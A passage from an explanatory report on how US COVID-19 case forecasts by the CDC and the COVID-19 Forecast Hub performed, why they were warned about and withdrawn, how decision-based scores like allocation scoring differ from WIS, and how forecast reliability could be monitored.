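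Then a wave begins. The method misses four weeks in a row, and the setting drops to 0.1275, 0.08, 0.0325 and finally −0.015. For the next seven weeks the intervals are infinite. If there are no more misses, coverage over the 74 weeks is 70/74, or 94.6%. That is almost exactly the target, yet the method gave no useful interval for the first eleven weeks of the wave. With forecasts four weeks ahead, it would react even later.

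The simple rule that adjusts $q_t$ avoids infinite intervals, but its guarantee is weaker. With a fixed $\eta$ equal to a tenth of the largest possible error, the average miss rate after $T$ weeks is within $11/T$ of its target. After 74 weeks this margin is still 15 percentage points, so the rule guarantees only about 80% coverage when the target is 95%.

Cleverer engineering can't remove this limit entirely. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that guaranteeing coverage at every moment, without any assumptions about the data, would require intervals that are always infinitely wide. Gibbs and Candès prove a result for shorter windows, but it weakens as the best setting changes faster, and they tuned their method for windows of 500 days, far longer than most of the pandemic's waves.

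## How should forecasts with uneven errors be used in public-health decisions?

Health officials can use case forecasts as one piece of evidence among several, but shouldn't rely on them to time the response to a surge, because the forecasts fail most during surges. The CDC was slow to act on this problem. It first warned readers about its case forecasts in November 2020 and stopped publishing them thirteen months later. There is little record of which decisions the forecasts changed in the meantime, so it is hard to say how much good or harm they did.

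### What officials used forecasts for

According to the CDC, case forecasts helped officials decide when to introduce measures such as social distancing, how strict to make them, and where to send medical resources. Forecasts of admissions helped hospitals order equipment, plan staffing and schedule elective operations.

White and colleagues, who worked at California's health department, report that the state launched a website in June 2020 to bring together forecasts from several groups. Along with other evidence, these models helped inform stay-at-home orders, vaccine distribution, and the return of a mask mandate when Omicron emerged. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) cites a team that used forecasts to plan transfers of ventilators between states and to recommend vaccine trial sites to a major sponsor. A vaccine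 trial needs enough infections among its participants to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated, so it helps to choose sites where cases are expected to be high.

Most of this evidence comes from people who made or commissioned the forecasts, and "helped to inform" can also describe forecasts that didn't change the decision. California's officials knew that a new variant had arrived, regardless of what the models predicted. Measuring a forecast's influence would require recording what officials planned before they saw it and what they did afterwards. Gerding and colleagues looked for explicit links between how researchers scored epidemic forecasts and how people used those forecasts, and found none.

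The evidence of harm is no better. In *A case study in model failure?*, Chin, Samia and colleagues examined four models' predictions of daily deaths in New York in spring 2020 because of concern that influential forecasts may have been misleading. But a large error in an influential forecast doesn't show that officials would have decided differently with a better one.

Public communication is the best-documented use of these forecasts. On 22 July 2021, Bloomberg's *Covid Increase in Hot-Spot U.S. States Is Forecast to Worsen* (2021) reported that, according to the CDC's ensemble, cases would probably rise to 306,909 in the week ending 14 August, 39% more than in the week before the article. Authorities reported about 897,000, the figure that Metaculus' *How many new coronavirus cases will the United States report* (2021) used to settle a forecasting question. Cases had roughly quadrupled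 in four weeks, growing about as much each week as the ensemble had predicted for the whole month. An exact figure such as 306,909 also looks far more precise than a prediction interval.

### How the CDC published and withdrew its case forecasts

The CDC first posted ensemble case forecasts on 6 August 2020 and, as results came in, checked how often reported case numbers fell within the forecast intervals. By November, this coverage had dropped below 50%. In the 25 November edition of *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020), the agency told readers that more case numbers than expected had fallen outside the intervals, which might not reflect the full range of possible outcomes.

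Three weeks later, the CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020) no longer included the warning. It had returned by 4 August 2021, during the Delta wave, in *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2021), published by HHS, the CDC's parent department. The Nation Thailand's *U.S. COVID-19 hospitalizations, deaths likely to increase in next 4 weeks* quoted it the following week. The table shows the national forecasts for four weeks ahead.

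| Published | Week forecast | Predicted cases | Upper limit divided by lower | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2020 | to 19 December | 1.1 to 2.5 million | 2.3 | yes |
| Mid-December 2020 | to 9 January | 1.2 to 2.3 million | 1.9 | no |
| 4 August 2021 | to 28 August | 0.35 to 1.8 million | 5.1 | yes |
| 11 August 2021 | to 4 September | 0.55 to 2.34 million | 4.3 | yes |

The intervals of August 2021 were much wider, so they reflected the uncertainty better but were not very helpful. Mid-August had 897,000 reported cases, and the range published on 4 August allowed for that number to fall by more than half or to double over the next two weeks.

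The Hub limited its official case forecasts to two weeks ahead on 6 September 2021, and to one week ahead on 27 September. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who led the Hub and the two forecasting centres that the CDC funded, explain that the ensemble's 95% intervals had contained about 90% of case counts one week ahead, but fewer than 80% three and four weeks ahead.

They set no criteria in advance. After looking at the results, they settled on an informal rule that a forecast was too unreliable to publish if its 95% intervals contained less than 50% of the observed values for more than three weeks in a row. Very wide intervals could pass this test, so they also checked whether the ensemble beat the baseline.

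The rule is sensible but slow for long horizons. If every four-week forecast starting on a given Monday is bad, the fourth bad result comes almost seven weeks after that Monday. For one-week forecasts, it comes in less than four weeks.

The CDC used different criteria from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub and changed them over time, so it could publish forecasts for all four weeks when the Hub's official ensemble covered only one. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, as the Omicron wave began. The Hub was still publishing a one-week forecast on 28 December, with an interval from about 1.06 to 2.03 million cases (COVID-19 Forecast Hub, 2021).

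The CDC's explanation appears in HHS's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022), dated 26 January. Case forecasts had recently been unreliable at all four horizons, so the agency would keep collecting them but would not publish summaries until it saw "sustained improvements in performance". It did not define these. It also advised against relying on any of its ensemble forecasts for decisions about whether or when trends would change rapidly. (A later page, the CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling*, says case forecasts stopped in February 2022, but the January notice shows that the summaries had ended by then.)

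The CDC therefore knew about the problem within four months of its first case forecast. One wave was weak evidence for ending the forecasts, but it was enough to justify keeping the warning. In mid-December 2020, readers saw a fairly narrow interval and no warning, a few weeks before the ensemble missed January's steep fall in cases.

### What replaced case forecasts

The CDC continued to publish forecasts of deaths until March 2023. It also kept forecasting hospital admissions, with a pause from May 2024 while the Hub rebuilt its systems. The agency says it focuses on admissions because hospitals report them widely, the numbers are usually large enough to forecast, and hospitals can respond to a surge by adding staff or delaying operations. In June 2025 the Hub began accepting forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19, and the CDC has displayed these since February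 2026.

Admission forecasts can be vague too. In summer 2022, Becker's Hospital Review's *3 COVID-19 forecasts to know this week* reported a CDC forecast of 3,500 to 14,700 daily admissions about three weeks ahead, at a time when the average was about 6,300. It also reported a projection that daily cases would rise by 11.1% in two weeks, so case forecasts from other sources were still reaching hospital managers after the CDC had stopped publishing its own.

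For infections, the CDC now estimates the current trend instead of future numbers. *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* (2024) gives the probability that infections are growing in each state and in smaller areas that share hospitals, meaning that the reproduction number is above 1. This avoids the hardest part of forecasting, predicting when the trend will change. But a hospital can't use it to predict how many beds it will need in three weeks.

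The probability that infections are growing is also easy to misread as a measure of how fast they are growing. *Map shows where COVID cases surging amid Perijove variant spread* (Edwards and Skinner, 2026) reported that in early December 2026, the CDC estimated that infections were growing or likely growing in 45 states, with a probability of growth above 99% in 37 of them. A probability of 99% means that the CDC is confident that infections are growing, not that they are "surging", as the headline puts it. Infections growing by 3% a week could produce that probability as well as infections that are doubling. The CDC says that the estimates show only direction and advises using them alongside other measures.

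Rivers (2026), in *Outbreak Outlook*, combined several indicators on 13 September 2026. The share of positive tests had levelled off at around 5.6%, COVID-19 had accounted for 0.6% of emergency visits for a second week, and infections were steady or declining in 15 states. Rivers concluded that the summer wave was at or just past its peak, but allowed that this might be wrong. Combining indicators helps to recognize a peak when it arrives, but not weeks before.

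### When a larger error does less harm

The harm from a forecast depends on the decision someone makes with it. Suppose officials use a forecast to split 100 beds 60/40 between two regions, but 90 patients need a bed in the first region and 30 in the second. Thirty patients in the first region go without a bed while 10 beds in the second stay empty. Even the best split would have left 20 patients without a bed, so relying on the forecast left 10 more without one.

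Gerding and colleagues turned this calculation into a score. If region $i$ gets $x_i$ of the $K$ available beds and needs $y_i$, the allocation score is

$$\sum_i \max(0,\; y_i - x_i) \;-\; \max\Big(0,\; \sum_i y_i - K\Big).$$

The first term is the total unmet need, and the second is the unavoidable part of it. A perfect score is zero.

To score a forecast, first use it to find the split of beds between regions that minimizes expected unmet need. This split gives every region the same predicted probability of running short. If one region had a 30% chance and another a 10% chance, moving a bed from the second to the first would be three times as likely to help a patient as to harm one.

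Uneven errors matter a great deal when officials divide beds among regions, but an error that is the same everywhere may not matter at all. The table compares two forecasts for the same regions, assuming officials split the beds in proportion to predicted need.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted need (actual need: 90 and 30) | 45 and 15 | 60 and 40 |
| Total absolute error | 60 | 40 |
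| Split of 100 beds | 75 and 25 | 60 and 40 |
| Avoidable unmet need | 0 | 10 |

Forecast A has the larger error, but it gets the ratio between the regions right and costs nothing.

If officials were deciding how many beds to buy, forecast A would be the worse one, because it predicts only half the need. If a bed costs $C$ and the loss when a patient goes without one is $L$, the best number to buy is the forecast's quantile at level $1 - C/L$, which is the 0.9 quantile when the loss is ten times the cost. WIS can be understood as an average over many ratios of cost to loss, which makes it a reasonable general score when nobody knows what the forecast is for.

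Gerding and colleagues tried the score on two-week-ahead forecasts of hospital admissions during the first Omicron wave. They imagined dividing 15,000 units of a resource among the states and Washington DC, with each new patient needing one unit. These are some of the results for 3 January 2022, when hospitals admitted 19,581 people with COVID-19.

| Method | Avoidable unmet need | Average WIS |
|---|---|---|
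| Columbia University's model | 669 | 133 |
| Split by population, no forecast | 865 | none |
| Hub ensemble | 873 | 159 |
| SIkJalpha | 995 | 91 |
| Baseline | 1,175 | 170 |
| Bucky | 1,358 | 102 |

Bucky's forecasts had a 23% lower weighted interval score (WIS) than Columbia's, but they led to twice as much avoidable unmet need. Columbia's forecasts were generally too low, but they captured the differences between states better. Allocating resources using Bucky's forecasts would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California.

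Over 13 weeks, the ensemble was the only forecast to beat splitting by population, with an average score of 389 compared with 464 (lower is better). The difference amounts to 75 patients on a day when officials hand out 15,000 units. When there are far too few units or more than enough, almost any reasonable split does about equally well.

The exercise was hypothetical and covered a single wave. The teams did not know their forecasts would be judged this way, and the researchers had to fill in the parts of each distribution that the submitted quantiles left out. The results are good evidence that WIS can rank models differently from a decision-based score, but weaker evidence about which model officials should have used.

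The score also does not account for fairness, as Gerding and colleagues acknowledge. In the example with 90 and 30 patients, a 70/30 split of the beds leaves 20 patients without a bed in the first region and none in the second. A 90/10 split leaves none without a bed in the first region and 20 in the second, two thirds of its patients. Both splits get a perfect score of zero. Unmet need could be weighted more heavily in some places, but someone would have to choose the weights.

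### Did forecasting fail?

The best-known argument that COVID-19 forecasting failed predates the Hub's case forecasts. In June 2020, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) published an opinion piece that became the paper *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, results highly sensitive to those assumptions, a lack of transparency, groupthink and selective reporting, among other causes. *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) summarizes their strongest point, that governments were making decisions worth billions of dollars and needed more reliable information than forecasters gave them.

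The later record of US case forecasts supports their complaint about reliability, but not their claim that forecasts failed by being too pessimistic. Most US case forecasts were too low while cases were rising, which is more dangerous for a hospital than forecasts that are too high.

Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme risks, objected to basing decisions on a single predicted number, since epidemics can turn out vastly larger than expected. According to *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), he thought both the forecasters and their critics were wrong. The Hub partly met his objection by collecting quantiles, but the Bloomberg article shows how easily the public still ends up with a single number. Ioannidis and colleagues also recommend modelling the whole range of outcomes. Their position is milder than their paper's title, since they expect forecasting to continue and think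 some of its problems can be fixed.

*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, a later critique of the forecasts on the CDC's website, found that about two thirds of the models had larger percentage errors than a forecast of no change, and about a third did worse than a straight-line trend. It warns that publishing such models on an official website makes them look officially approved. The first figure is close to that of Lopez and colleagues, who found that 15 of 22 models failed to beat the baseline in the states, although they used WIS. Lopez and colleagues also found the Hub's ensemble among the most reliable forecasts, while the critique found no advantage for ensembles. The critique's use of percentage error may explain part of this difference, because that measure doesn't reward a realistic range of uncertainty.

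Reich and colleagues argue that the failure of case forecasts should not discredit other modelling. Death forecasts were mostly reliable, models helped to estimate the true death toll, and longer-term scenarios gave warning of new summer waves. Lopez and colleagues, many of whom made or coordinated the forecasts, conclude that nobody should base decisions on case forecasts alone, but that they may still help alongside data on cases, admissions and deaths. The best argument for this view is that officials have to assume something about next month. Someone who ignores all forecasts will often assume that case numbers will stay the same, and the ensemble was more accurate than that assumption on average.

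The critics have the stronger case on forecasts of cases several weeks ahead, at least for timing a response. The defenders are right that this is little evidence against death forecasts, or against case forecasts one week ahead in quiet periods. Their claim that case forecasts are useful alongside other indicators is plausible but untested. Testing it would require comparing decisions made with the indicators alone to decisions made with both the indicators and the forecasts. Gerding and colleagues suggest a similar comparison with experts' own allocations.

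### Monitoring forecasts in use

Anyone who keeps using forecasts with uneven errors needs a system for detecting when and where the forecasts fail. Health agencies and researchers have tried several parts of such a system, mostly separately.

Archiving is the best-established practice. The Hub stored every forecast with a time stamp, and in January 2026 the CDC (2026) deposited its published ensemble forecasts of cases and deaths in a research archive. Keeping the case counts as they stood on each date is just as important, because without them nobody can tell whether a model failed or received wrong data. Schienle describes a German system for 2024–25 that also handled revisions in real time, by estimating the revised values of the latest counts before forecasting from them.

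Researchers have scored forecasts by place, population group and epidemic phase, but mostly too late to help during a wave. The Hub published monthly evaluations and a public dashboard during the pandemic. The full analysis by county size and phase came out in May 2024, more than two years after the CDC withdrew the forecasts, and the fairness audit followed in 2025. The CDC published its evaluation of the 2025–26 influenza season on 30 September 2026, about four months after the last forecasts, which is soon enough to improve the next season's forecasts. During a wave, nobody knows which week will be the peak, so a weekly report would have to sort places by recent growth instead.

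In California's smallest counties, the best model could change with every variant, so officials there take a risk if they switch to whichever model has lately done best in their county. In Trinity County, for example, a simple growth model was most often the best in the Alpha and Omicron periods, and Columbia's model was most often the best in the Delta period. White and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict the best model for each county and day from factors such as population and local growth. It was right 61% of the time for forecasts 7 days ahead and 68% of the time for forecasts 21 days ahead. It would probably do worse in a new wave, because if the researchers split the days at random for testing, as is usual, the algorithm was trained on days close to each test day.

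During the pandemic, the main thing missing was a rule, set in advance, for when to issue warnings about forecasts and when to withdraw them. The Hub chose its rule after seeing the results, and the CDC's criteria kept changing. Their experience suggests that a rule should specify the forecast horizon, the measure of performance, how many bad weeks trigger a response, what that response is, and the conditions for bringing a forecast back. Reich and colleagues would want to see good forecasts during both the rise and the fall of a new wave before restoring the longer horizons, because forecasts at those horizons could look accurate for months and then fail.

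An agency can issue a warning about a forecast on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw it, because a false warning does less harm. Suppose the agency marks a state's forecast as unreliable after two one-week misses in a row. If the 95% intervals were perfectly calibrated and misses were independent, the chance of two in a row would be 1 in 400. Across 52 states and territories, that would cause about seven false warnings a year. Requiring three in a row would reduce this to about one every three years, but would delay each warning by a week. Real misses come in clusters, so the agency should first try the rule on archived forecasts.

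After a warning, someone should check the data before the model is refitted. New York City's staff did this for clusters of cases. For case forecasts, it is a reasonable precaution that still needs testing. If the case reports are wrong, refitting would build their errors into the model. If the epidemic has changed direction, a wider forecast interval or a plain warning may be more useful to officials than a refitted model.
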